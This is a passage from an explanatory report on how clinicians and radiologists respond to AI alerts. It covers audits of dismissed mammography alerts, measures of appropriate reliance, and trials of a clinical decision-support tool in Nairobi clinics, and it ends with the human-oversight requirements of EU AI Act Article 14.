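|---|---|---|
| Clearly visible | 3 | 3 |
| Visible in hindsight | 14 | 4 |
| Not visible | 56 | 15 |
| Not visible even after symptoms appeared | 9 | 2 |

Of the 24 classified cancers that the system flagged, 17 had no visible lesion on the screening mammogram. Case-level scoring would count all 17 alerts as correct and charge a reader who dismissed them with 17 errors. Some of these alerts were probably correct by chance. The system flagged about 12% of women without a screen-detected cancer, so it would have flagged about 7 of the 56 women with invisible lesions by chance alone. It flagged 15, so it may also have picked up faint signs that the readers could not see.

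The results were more favourable in an American study, *Mammographic classification of interval breast cancers and artificial intelligence performance* (2025), in which at least three radiologists classified 148 cancers diagnosed within a year of a normal mammogram. They judged that 17% were reading errors and that another 26% had shown minimal signs on which a reader could have acted. The AI system flagged about 90% of the cancers in both groups. British interval cancers may be diagnosed up to three years after screening, so more of the American cancers were probably already present at the screen. The software was less successful at marking where the cancers were, locating only 35% to 68% of them across the various visible categories.

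### Hindsight in review

Reviewers who know that a woman had cancer are more likely to find it on her old mammogram. *Influence of review design on percentages of missed interval breast cancers* (2005) measured this effect in Norway by having six radiologists review earlier mammograms from 231 interval cancer cases in several ways. The study classed 19.9% of the cancers as missed when each radiologist read the mammograms blind, mixed with others, and 35.9% when the radiologists knew about the cancers.

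The definition of "missed" mattered even more than the knowledge. The share of cancers counted as missed was 16.8% if at least four of the six radiologists had to score the mammogram as "probably benign" or worse, but only 1.3% if they had to score it as "probably malignant" or worse. A service could substantially change the figure it reported by choosing the rule after seeing the results.

The scores that readers recorded at the time help check for hindsight bias. *Breast cancer missed at screening* (Hovda, Larsen and colleagues, 2023) compared them with the verdicts of a panel that knew the outcomes. At least one of the two original radiologists had given a suspicious score to 21% of the interval cancers that the panel called missed, and to 8% of those it thought had not been visible. The panel's verdicts were therefore related to what readers had noticed years earlier, so hindsight doesn't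 explain all of them. But for the other 79% of the cancers called missed, both radiologists, working independently, had seen nothing worth marking.

Some teams limit hindsight by controlling the order in which reviewers see the evidence. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, two radiologists looked at the screening mammogram first and then the one taken at diagnosis, but they knew that every woman had developed cancer. *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening* describes a stricter method, in which five radiologists first scored the mammograms blind. All five scored 53 of the 110 cases as normal, and the team accepted that those cancers had not been visible. The radiologists then discussed the other 57 cases while viewing the diagnostic images and pathology.

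A review of overrides can use the same two stages. Reviewers should see exactly what the expert saw, including the AI system's marks and any earlier mammograms, and their cases should mix dismissed cancers with dismissed false alarms. Suppose that in the invented audit, independent reviewers would have recalled 8 of the 24 women with cancer (33%) and 10% of the dismissed women without it. They would then have passed the other 16 women with cancer, as the original expert did. Without the healthy women for comparison, the service couldn't tell whether its reviewers had recognised cancers or were simply quick to recall.

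### When the software changes

An update can change which women the system flags while barely changing its overall performance. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran two versions of Transpara on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations. Of 200 interval cancers, the old version gave the highest risk score to 90 and the new version to 89, but only 66 cancers received that score from both.

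If an update makes the software flag fainter cancers in place of some it used to flag, experts will dismiss more correct alerts even if they are no more stubborn than before. PRAIM's software went through ten updates, and its developer changed the underlying AI models three times, so the study's 48% acceptance rate is an average over several different systems.

The alert rate can change even when the AI does not. In the Aberdeen data, a software upgrade to the mammography machines roughly tripled the share of women whom Mia flagged, from between 8.3% and 13.2% a month to between 23.8% and 38.6%. The first human readers' recall rates barely changed. The vendor had to set a separate operating point for images from each version of the machines' software.

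A service should therefore calculate its rates separately for each combination of AI version, machine software and operating point. Each rate then rests on fewer alerts, which widens its interval. If an update came halfway through the invented audit, each half might have 20 correct alerts, and a dismissal rate of 60% in either half would have an interval of 39% to 78%. Running the new version on the old images would show which alerts it would have raised, but not how the experts would have responded to them.

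### Testing a sample of dismissed alerts

Blinded reviewers can't see more than the experts they are checking, so if an AI system detects a cancer that people can't see on the image, the reviewers will always judge the dismissal reasonable. Further tests, such as ultrasound or MRI, could find some of these cancers. A screening service could give these tests to a random sample of consenting women whose alerts its experts had dismissed, and have results within weeks.

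The sample has to be random because doctors who choose whom to test will choose the women who worry them most. It also has to be large. Suppose the service in the audit tests 100 of the 894 women and finds 3 cancers. The simplest estimate is that 3% of all dismissed alerts were correct, which is about 27 women and implies a dismissal rate of 63%. But the interval around 3 in 100 runs from 1.0% to 8.5%, or about 9 to 76 women, so the dismissal rate could be anywhere from 36% to 83%. A sample of 100 also has about a 6% chance of including none of the 24 cancers, in which case the service might conclude that it had no problem.

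Begg and Greenes devised a standard correction for verification bias that applies the results from tested people to similar people who were not tested. A simulation study found such corrections inadequate when there are few false negatives. In an audit of overrides, the false negatives are the dismissed cancers, so no correction can make up for having found only three.

A service can find more of the dismissed cancers with the same number of tests by choosing more women with high AI scores. If 16 of the 24 dismissed cancers were among the 200 highest-scoring alerts, testing a random half of those 200 would find about 8, provided the tests could detect them. The service would still have to test some of the other 694 women, or its estimate would apply only to women with high scores. Tests as sensitive as MRI might also find small cancers that would never have caused symptoms, so the sample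 could make the experts' dismissals look more harmful than they were.

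## Experiments that separate bias from justified disagreement

An audit can show that experts dismissed 24 correct alerts, but not why. The experts may have given the alerts too little weight, or they may have looked carefully at the marked areas and seen nothing suspicious. Experiments can separate these explanations because researchers control what the expert sees and when.

### Judgements before and after advice

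In the most common design, the expert judges a case alone, sees the advice and then judges it again. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people relied on AI appropriately, 20 of which used this design or a longer version of it.

When the judgement is a number, researchers can calculate the weight of advice, which is how far the person moves towards the advice as a share of the whole distance:

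weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 20% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, the AI system estimates 40%, and the pathologist's final answer is 25%. The pathologist has moved 5 of the 20 percentage points towards the AI's estimate, so the weight of advice is 5/20, or 0.25. It would be 0 if the pathologist had ignored the advice and 1 if the pathologist had fully adopted it.

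The ideal weight of advice is usually below 1, unlike the ideal w in the update rule for alerts. If the pathologist and the system are equally accurate, the best answer is normally the average of their estimates, a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0.25 is therefore evidence of bias only if researchers know how accurate each one is. The measure also becomes erratic when the two estimates are close, because the formula divides by the difference between them.

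For yes-or-no decisions, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures:

relative AI reliance = wrong first judgements corrected after right advice / all wrong first judgements followed by right advice

relative self-reliance = right first judgements kept after wrong advice / all right first judgements followed by wrong advice

In a made-up example, a radiologist reads 100 test mammograms. Working alone, the radiologist gets 72 right, and the AI system gets 80 right.

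| First judgement | Advice | Cases | Final judgement right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 7 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 |

Relative AI reliance is 7/20, or 35%, and relative self-reliance is 9/12, or 75%. The radiologist finishes with 76 right answers, more than when working alone but fewer than the AI system.

The same radiologist's final answer matched the AI system's in 11 of the 20 cases where the system was wrong. In 8 of those 11, the radiologist had already made the same mistake before seeing the system's answer, so an analysis that ignored first judgements would make the radiologist look heavily over-reliant. About 10 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this simpler analysis.

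Schemmer and colleagues exclude the 68 cases in which the first judgement and the advice agree, because they can't tell from an unchanged answer whose judgement the person relied on. Their measures therefore miss false confirmation, which accounted for most of the errors in Rosenbacke's experiment with doctors.

Schemmer's team tested the measures on 199 people recruited online, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The team chose the reviews so that the AI system judged half of them correctly. Participants who saw only the system's answer corrected 29.6% of their wrong judgements when the advice was right, and kept 71.9% of their right judgements when it was wrong. The team took the second figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

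When participants disagreed with the system, they switched to its answer 29.6% of the time if it was right and 28.1% of the time if it was wrong. These similar rates suggest that they could not tell good advice from bad, and they mostly kept their own answer in both cases. When the system also highlighted the words behind its answer, the rates were 38.9% and 30.5%, so those participants were perhaps slightly better at telling the difference.

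The design has other weaknesses. Recording a first judgement may make people reluctant to change it, so the experiment can create some of the stubbornness it measures. People may also change their minds because they look twice, and measuring how often that happens requires a control group that judges each case twice without advice. 20 of the 22 reviewed studies used novices, who may treat advice very differently from how experts do.

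### The same advice from a different source

Researchers can test for prejudice against machines by giving everyone the same advice and randomly varying its stated source, as in Gaube's experiment with chest X-rays. Any difference in responses beyond chance must then come from the stated source.

However, the label can have an effect without prejudice. If radiologists know that AI systems raise more false alarms than their colleagues do, they are right to give less weight to a mark labelled as AI. To rule this out, researchers would have to convince them that both sources are equally accurate. The design also fails if the radiologists don't believe the label, for example because no colleague would mark an obviously harmless spot.

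The Strasbourg experiment randomized who did the first reading and whether second readers knew who had done it. It never presented an AI system's marks as a radiologist's, or the reverse, so Sossavi and colleagues used a statistical analysis to separate the quality of the first reading from the second readers' response to it.

They first estimated the total effect, which is the change in final decisions when AI replaces a human first reader. This effect depends on both the accuracy of the first reading and how second readers treat it. The odds of a correct final decision were about a quarter lower when AI read first (odds ratio 0.75, confidence interval 0.58 to 0.97). Because the study assigned first readers at random, this estimate needs few further assumptions.

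The controlled direct effect compares second readers' decisions after AI and human first readings that were equally correct or equally wrong. Its odds ratio is 2.14 in favour of AI, the opposite direction from the total effect.

Replacing a human first reader with an AI system can make final decisions worse even if second readers are better at correcting the AI system's mistakes. Suppose the human reads 850 of 1,000 cases correctly and the AI system reads 740 correctly. Second readers keep 98% of the correct readings from either source, but correct 45% of the AI system's mistakes and only 30% of the human's. They then make about 878 correct decisions after the human and 842 after the AI system.

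Estimating the controlled direct effect requires a strong assumption. It assumes that when AI and human first readings are equally right or wrong, they don't differ in anything else that affects the second reader's success, apart from factors the analysis adjusts for. Random assignment makes the two groups of women similar overall, but it doesn't ensure that the women whose first reading was wrong are similar. The assumption may well have failed in Strasbourg, where some of the AI system's false alarms were easy to spot. Sossavi and colleagues adjusted for breast density, which is a poor proxy for how obvious a mistake was.

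Their published model also gives a single odds ratio for right and wrong first readings, which could hide a difference between the two. Second readers may have been better at correcting the AI system's mistakes but worse at keeping its correct flags, as the 13 dismissed cancers suggest. A stronger experiment would give all readers the same right and wrong marks, but tell some that the marks came from an AI system and others that they came from a colleague, so that the mistakes were equally obvious in both groups.

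### The best available decision

Even a perfect experiment on labels can't show whether experts should have accepted an alert. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by comparing people's decisions with the best decision available from their own judgement and the AI system's advice. A person who follows advice that was probably right has decided well, even if the advice turns out to be wrong.

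The benchmark is an imaginary decision-maker who knows how often the person and the AI system are right in each kind of case, and follows whichever is more likely to be right. If some mistakes are worse than others, the decision-maker also allows for that. The baseline is the score from always following the person or always following the system, whichever is better.

Suppose the radiologist in the earlier example had recorded their confidence in each first judgement. Suppose also that, in the 32 disagreements, the AI system was right in 14 of the 16 cases where the radiologist was unsure, but in only 6 of the 16 where they were confident.

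- Always following the AI system gives 80 right answers, which is the baseline.
- Following the system only when the radiologist is unsure gives 84, which is the benchmark.
- The radiologist got 76, having followed the system in 10 disagreements.

If the radiologist had chosen all 10 from the unsure cases, the expected score would have been 79.5. The radiologist therefore lost 4.5 of the 8 answers relative to the benchmark by following the system too rarely, and the other 3.5 by following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues call these reliance loss and discrimination loss. To compare experiments, they divide both losses by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline.

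This separation can change what an experiment seems to show. Bansal and colleagues asked people to answer law school admission test questions with AI advice, and suspected that explanations made them rely on the AI too much. Guo's team reanalysed the data and agreed that people followed the AI more often than they should have. But this hurt their performance much less than choosing the wrong questions on which to follow it.

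The team also reanalysed an experiment by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's followed it at a rate closer to the ideal, but were no better, and perhaps slightly worse, at choosing when to follow it. In a third experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the benchmark scored barely higher than always following the AI. Such an experiment gives people almost no chance to show good judgement about when to disagree.

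How much an expert can gain from an alert depends on what the system adds to the expert's own reading. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that an AI system can be accurate alone and still add almost nothing for an expert who has already drawn the same evidence from the X-ray. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) found that five AI models for chest X-rays each had useful information missing from radiologists' written reports, and that the reports had information missing from the models. Radiologists don't write down everything they notice, though, so this comparison may overstate how much the models would have added to their readings.

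The benchmark is hard to calculate for mammograms because every image is different. If researchers treat each image as a separate category, the imaginary decision-maker in effect knows the answer and will accept a correct alert even when no tumour is visible. Guo and colleagues use this decision-maker's performance as an upper limit and group similar cases to obtain a lower limit. Judging arbitrators against the upper limit would count sensible dismissals of correct alerts as errors.

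### Discrimination and criterion

Signal detection theory, a method for studying decisions under uncertainty, can separate two reasons why experts dismiss correct alerts. They may discriminate poorly, meaning that correct and wrong alerts look much alike to them, or they may have a strict criterion, meaning that they need strong evidence before they accept any alert.

Let H be the share of correct alerts that experts accept and F the share of wrong alerts that they accept. The function z converts each share into a position on a standard bell curve:

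discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a higher c means a stricter criterion. The first row below uses the invented audit from the previous section, and the other two describe hypothetical services.

| Service | Correct alerts accepted | Wrong alerts accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audited service | 40% | 9.4% | 1.06 | 0.79 |
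| Service B | 70% | 29% | 1.08 | 0.01 |
| Service C | 40% | 25% | 0.42 | 0.46 |

The audited service and service C both dismiss 60% of correct alerts, but service C's experts are much worse at telling correct alerts from wrong ones. Service B's experts tell them apart about as well as the audited service's experts do, but accept alerts more readily. Given the audit's 1,000 alerts, they would find 12 more cancers than the audited service but also cause about 188 more false recalls.

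The right criterion depends on how common cancer is and how harmful each mistake would be, so a strict criterion is not in itself a bias. The results imply how the experts weigh those harms. If the bell curves for correct and wrong alerts have the same spread, multiplying d′ by c gives the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio at which experts begin to accept an alert. For the audited service, that likelihood ratio is 2.3. Since the audit had 24 wrong alerts for each correct one, the experts accept an alert once the probability of cancer reaches about 9%. They act as if a missed cancer were about 10 times as bad as a false recall. If the programme's policy treats a missed cancer as 50 times as bad, their criterion is too strict.

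The same distinction helps interpret experiments on explanations. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people corrected more of their wrong judgements when explanations included examples than when they used only features of the case. But people who saw examples also kept fewer of their right judgements than those who saw no explanation. This looks more like a looser criterion for accepting the AI's advice than better discrimination between right and wrong advice.

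When most of an AI's advice is right, people can raise their combined score just by following it more often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. It warns against concluding that the explanations helped people recognise correct advice, because the increase in how often people followed the AI did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice.

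A low d′, meaning poor discrimination, can still have more than one cause. Experts may glance at marks too briefly to judge them, or the system may detect cancers that nobody can see.

### Where readers look

An eye tracker records where readers look and for how long. Readers who dismiss a correct alert without looking at the marked area have not checked it. If they study the area for several seconds and then dismiss the alert, inattention is a much less likely explanation.

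In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of three radiologists as they read 180 chest X-rays, 120 of which showed a nodule or mass. In the first session, the images had boxes that imitated the output of a system with 80% sensitivity and specificity. At least two weeks later, the radiologists read the same images without boxes.

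On the 96 images with a correct box, the radiologists looked at the abnormality 1.3 seconds sooner and for 1.3 seconds longer than they did without the box. They also looked over more of the lungs and spent 4.9 seconds longer on the whole image, so the boxes did not cut the rest of the search short.

The effect on searching may depend on the type of image. According to Matsumoto and colleagues, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* found that radiologists also looked at lesions for longer with AI, but their gaze covered less of the breast.

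The accuracy figures imply that the three radiologists dismissed 31 of the 288 correct boxes they saw. The gaze analysis combined accepted and dismissed boxes, so it can't show whether they looked properly at those 31. A useful next step would be to compare how long readers looked at dismissed correct boxes and at dismissed wrong ones. If they looked longer at the correct ones, they had probably noticed something unusual and then dismissed it.

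This was a small pilot study. The session with boxes always came first, so some of the extra time could be due to unfamiliarity with the images. The tracker also failed to capture enough data for 41 of the 288 pairs of readings.

Eye tracking also has more basic limits. People can look straight at a tumour without recognising it, and notice something without looking directly at it. A long look does not show what the reader was thinking. When an alert follows a normal reading, a brief look at the box may be reasonable, because the reader may have studied that area a minute earlier. Researchers need to record eye movements during both readings to check this.

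### Simulated arbitration

Many studies of AI in screening run a system on old mammograms and calculate what would have happened if it had replaced a reader. When the system disagrees with the remaining reader about a case that never went to arbitration, researchers have to simulate the arbitrators' decision, often by assuming that they would be as accurate as they were in past disagreements between human readers.

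The London study shows how much this assumption can matter, because real arbitrators judged its cases. In the human arm, they upheld about 41% of the flags on cancers that were found only later. A simulation that applied the same rate to the 124 women with such flags in the AI arm would predict about 51 recalls, but the arbitrators recalled 31. With 20 more recalls, the AI arm's lead in sensitivity would have been about 4 percentage points instead of 1.2, and a finding of no clear difference might have become evidence that AI improved detection.

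Some simulations instead use the replaced reader's original decision as the arbitrator's. This is also unrealistic, because arbitrators see the other opinions and marks before they decide, and the replaced reader may not have seen them. Two readers tend to miss the same difficult cancers, so the replaced reader is likely to reject many of the flags that only AI would raise.

Researchers can also simulate AI's influence by assuming that people adopt its answer in some share of disagreements, but the result then depends largely on that assumption. The radiologist in the earlier example had 72 right answers before seeing any advice. If the simulated radiologist switches in half of the disagreements where the AI system is right and in none where it is wrong, the score rises to 82. Reversing those rates lowers the score to 66, and switching in half of all disagreements gives 76. Such calculations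 can show how much bad behaviour a workflow could tolerate, but not how experts will behave.

### Test sets with too many cancers

Experiments often use enriched sets, which contain far more cancers than ordinary screening, because otherwise each reader would need to examine thousands of mammograms. In the Strasbourg study, 39% of the women had cancer. Sossavi and colleagues warn that this may have made readers more vigilant, and that the correction rates do not apply directly to a screening programme.

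They also reweighted their results to a cancer prevalence of 0.6%, which gave estimated recall rates of 16.8% when a radiologist read first and 20.8% when AI did, compared with 3.9% in the London study's AI arm. Reweighting corrects the mix of cases, but it can't change decisions that readers made when more than a third of the women had cancer. The lack of earlier mammograms probably also raised the recall rates.

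Readers who expect many cancers have good reason to accept an alert on weaker evidence, so they will accept more alerts, both correct and wrong. Their ability to tell the two apart should change less. A test set enriched with cancers is therefore better for comparing that ability than for estimating what share of correct alerts experts would dismiss in a clinic.

Sossavi and colleagues argue that comparisons between their groups remain valid because every group had the same enrichment. That is reasonable for the test itself, but the size of a difference may not carry over to screening. For example, if readers in a test accept nearly every correct alert, the test can show only a small difference between AI and human alerts.

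## What changes the way experts respond

Researchers have tested few of the proposed remedies on experts doing their ordinary work. The fullest test was in primary care clinics in Nairobi, where the share of visits that ended with a serious alert unresolved fell by about half after the clinics fixed the software and coached staff to use it. There is much less evidence from breast screening, where Warren and colleagues suggested several ways to stop arbitrators dismissing correct alerts but tested none of them.

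### Deciding before seeing the advice

Making people think about a case before they can accept the machine's answer can reduce automation bias. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think* by asking 199 people recruited online to choose lower-carbohydrate ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, some had to ask for its answer, and some had to wait for it. These participants relied less on wrong suggestions than people who saw a suggestion and an explanation straight away. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and the designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than others.

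Fogliato's experiment with veterinary radiologists, the closest later test on clinicians, used the first of these designs. Radiologists who had to answer first avoided more of the AI's mistakes but also accepted fewer of its corrections. Requiring a first judgement therefore seems to reduce automation bias partly by making experts rely too little on the AI, so it suits a system whose wrong alerts do more harm than its correct alerts do good.

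The MASAI trial used a similar order in live screening. According to Conti and colleagues, radiologists in the AI group read each mammogram without the software's marks and then looked again with them. In an early analysis, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.1 in the group screened without AI, with no effect on the recall rate. Looking first without the marks evidently didn't prevent the AI group from finding more cancers, but the trial can't show whether the order helped because no group saw the marks from the start.

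The London arbitrators looked at the images before seeing anyone's opinion, but did not have to record a decision at that stage. This might partly protect readers from anchoring on the AI's answer without committing them to an initial answer of their own. Nobody appears to have compared this approach with requiring readers to record a decision first.

### Changing what the alert displays

Most of the suggestions from Warren's team concern the alert itself. The team proposed showing the type of lesion, a confidence value for each box and more explanation of the output, so that experts would dismiss fewer correct alerts.

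Confidence values may not help much. Agarwal's radiologists saw a probability for every condition, yet they still gave the AI far too little weight and became less accurate when its prediction was uncertain. Showing scores will also give arbitrators a new reason to dismiss faint early cancers if the system gives those cancers low scores. The red triangle in Fogliato's experiment shows that a small change to the display can alter what experts report, but it prompted them to accept wrong flags as well as right ones.

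Explanations have a similar weakness. In the experiment on explanation styles, examples helped people correct their own mistakes but also led them to abandon right answers more often. Explanations could be especially harmful in the 36 London cases in which the system flagged a woman with cancer but marked the wrong place, because they would support a finding that wasn't there.

A box with a label such as "mass" or "calcification" is easier to check because the reader knows what to look for inside it. But many of the London readers thought the system flagged too many calcifications, so they might have dismissed boxes with that label more quickly, including the correct ones.

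Warren and colleagues also proposed that the system should analyse earlier mammograms and draw fewer false boxes. These changes would improve the alerts rather than persuade readers to accept them, so they could reduce both kinds of error. Raising the operating point is a cruder way to reduce false alarms. In Aberdeen, it would have cut the panel's reviews by a third but missed one more cancer.

### Training and feedback on outcomes

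The evidence so far doesn't show that training on a system's known failures helps experts tell correct alerts from wrong ones, though it should. The London readers had 100 practice cases with the answers shown but still dismissed three-quarters of the system's alerts on cancers that were found later. They might have done worse without the training, but the study had no untrained group to compare them with.

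The Strasbourg second readers, who had read about their AI system's typical mistakes, dismissed most of its false marks on large calcium deposits but also 13 of its correct flags. This study had no comparison group either. The choice of practice cases probably matters too, since showing only failures could teach readers to distrust a system that is usually right, and showing only successes could teach them to trust it too much. Conti and colleagues recommend training programmes and standard reading procedures to reduce bias in breast imaging, but these are only proposals.

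Readers in the London survey thought it would help to learn the outcomes of cases on which the AI had given an opinion. But a reader may wait three years to learn that a dismissed alert was correct, and services tend to review only the cancers. In the invented audit of 1,000 alerts, ten readers sharing the work equally would each have dismissed about 2 correct alerts and 87 wrong ones. A reader who heard only about the 2 cancers would reasonably conclude that they should accept more alerts, and might then recall many more healthy women. Feedback should therefore include a fair sample of the false alarms the reader correctly dismissed.

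### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year of supervised internship. In 2024 it introduced AI Consult, which used a large language model to comment on a clinician's notes when the clinician clicked a button. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians review 1,469 of these consultations. In 62% of them, the clinician had changed nothing in response to the advice.

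The clinicians also made the opposite error of accepting bad advice. The reviewers judged 115 of the AI's responses potentially harmful, and thought clinicians had adopted 67 of these at least in part. Clinicians may have been more willing to accept bad advice when it matched what they already planned to do, since inappropriate medication was the most common fault in both the AI's advice and the clinicians' own notes. Follow-up found no patients who had come to harm as a result.

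Some clinicians did not ask for advice at all because they felt confident about the case, according to *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*. Penda therefore rebuilt the tool so that it checked every visit without waiting for a request. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied this second version, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It graded its response to each part of the notes:

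- Green meant no concerns and appeared as a tick.
- Yellow meant moderate concerns and appeared as a bell, which the clinician could ignore.
- Red meant a safety-critical problem and appeared as a pop-up, which the clinician had to view and acknowledge before continuing.

Penda first considered checking the notes and showing any alerts when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it uncomfortable to take it back. The final version checked each part of the notes as soon as the clinician moved on to the next. This timing counters the tendency to confirm an earlier judgement, because the alert arrives after the clinician has written something but before committing to it in front of the patient.

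The team also adjusted the threshold for a red alert. Early versions raised too many about missing details of the patient's history, so Penda relaxed that rule but kept red alerts for missing vital signs such as temperature and pulse.

### Counting the alerts left in red

Penda randomly gave about half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the tool from 30 January to 18 April 2025. For the other half, the tool recorded its alerts without showing them. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits.

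Its main measure of how clinicians responded was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the software's last response to any part of the notes was red. Suppose a clinician prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic and receives a red alert. If the clinician removes the drug, the software checks the plan again and will probably return green or yellow. If the clinician acknowledges the alert but keeps the prescription, the visit is left in red.

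At first, 35–40% of visits ended with an alert still red, whether or not clinicians could see the alerts. Penda had trained the clinicians before the launch, but it found by shadowing them that the system often responded too late, so it rewrote the code to bring the average response time under three seconds. In March it began to promote the tool. Champions at each clinic coached their colleagues every week, managers praised clinicians who used the tool well, and clinicians were shown how often their own visits ended in red and how they ranked against their colleagues. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the comparison group.

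The faster software and the promotion overlapped, so the study cannot show how much each contributed. An expert who does not act on an alert because it arrived too late is not being stubborn, and coaching would not have fixed the delay.

Clinicians acting on more alerts explains only part of the fall in the left-in-red rate. The share of their visits in which any part of the notes first came back red also fell, from 45% to 35%, which suggests that they had learned to avoid the problems that triggered alerts. If they had kept resolving the same proportion of alerts as at the start, this alone would have lowered the left-in-red rate to about 30%. Learning therefore accounts for perhaps half of the improvement, although clinicians may partly have learned to write notes that satisfied the software.

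The left-in-red rate is a share of all visits and includes wrong alerts that clinicians were right to leave unresolved, so it doesn't measure how often clinicians dismissed correct alerts. Korom's team checked the alerts against the opinions of independent physicians, who did not know which clinicians had used the tool. The physicians found a treatment error in 68% of visits left in red for treatment, compared with 34% of those left in green. The treatment alerts were clearly informative, but the physicians found no important treatment error in about a third of the visits left in red. Alerts about tests were much less useful, with an error rate of 29% when the final response was red and 31% when it was green.

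### Effects on errors and patients

The same physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made fewer errors than those without it, and the difference was mostly larger after promotion began:

| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction after promotion began |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
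| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

In the later period, the tool prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. Korom and colleagues took the difference between the periods as evidence that active promotion helped. This difference is suggestive, but the confidence intervals for the two periods overlap for every type of error, and the software had also changed. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly about whether it contained an error.

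Pressure to clear red alerts could make clinicians accept wrong ones, especially when they can see how they rank against colleagues. The study did not report how often clinicians accepted wrong alerts. No type of error became more common with the tool. None of the 12 safety reports during the study involved harm caused by the tool's advice, but 12 reports are too few to rule out such harm. Visits were also longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

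Patients did not report a clear benefit. Eight days later, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could be due to chance. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and took part in the analysis, so a separate trial was important.

### The 2026 trial results

In that trial, published in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. They followed about 9,300 patients for 14 days to see whether treatment failed, for example because symptoms persisted and the patient had to return. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the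 odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of the tool, with a confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

The trial added no incentives to use the tool, so it is a better guide than Korom's study to what happens without a campaign to encourage use. However, it began four days after that study ended, so Penda had probably already coached some of the clinicians, which makes the comparison less clean.

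A panel of family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5%, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The override rate is 23% if partly following the advice counts as accepting the alert, and 80% if it counts as dismissing it. A service needs to settle this definition before comparing its override rate with others.

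The panel judged the clinicians' decisions about the advice unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Clinicians had ignored the advice completely in only 232 cases, so they had followed some or all of it in at least 484 of those 716. Perhaps they made the easy changes and left the important ones. Whatever the reason, persuading clinicians to respond to an alert evidently doesn't ensure that they respond well.

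### Making a strong alert harder to dismiss

To reduce hasty dismissals, a screening service could require readers to write a reason before dismissing an alert with a high score. The Aberdeen panel recorded its reasons, but no screening study appears to have compared dismissals with and without such a rule. Evidence from prescribing software suggests that firmer alerts change behaviour. At one hospital, mandatory alerts stopped nearly all the prescriptions that triggered them, while reminders stopped almost none. But if dismissing an alert takes more work than accepting it, readers will also be more inclined to accept wrong alerts. They may feel further pressure to accept if they fear that a lawyer will one day read their reasons.

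When a second opinion is required, experts share the extra work and the responsibility. Warren and colleagues mention another option, which is to send women with very high scores straight to recall, without arbitration. This prevents experts from dismissing correct alerts, but also wrong ones.

The invented audit illustrates the difference. Suppose the 200 highest-scoring dismissed alerts include 16 of the 24 dismissed cancers, and a second reader, like the blinded reviewers, would recall a third of the women with cancer and 10% of the others.

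| Rule for the 200 alerts | Women with cancer recalled | Healthy women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Let the dismissal stand | 0 | 0 |
| Ask for a second opinion | about 5 | about 18 |
| Send straight to recall | 16 | 184 |

Compared with a second opinion, automatic recall would bring back 11 more women with cancer and 166 more healthy women, or about 15 healthy women for each extra cancer. That could be worthwhile if further tests found the cancers, but if most of the tumours were still too small to find, recall would cause a lot of anxiety for little benefit. Warren's team also mention earlier follow-up or additional imaging for some groups of women, which might suit cases where the score is high but nobody can see a lesion. No trial has tested any of these rules by applying it to one group of women and not to another.

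### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them understand the systems' limits, interpret their output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. Those people must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case. A scheme that sent women straight to recall with nobody able to intervene might be hard to reconcile with these requirements.

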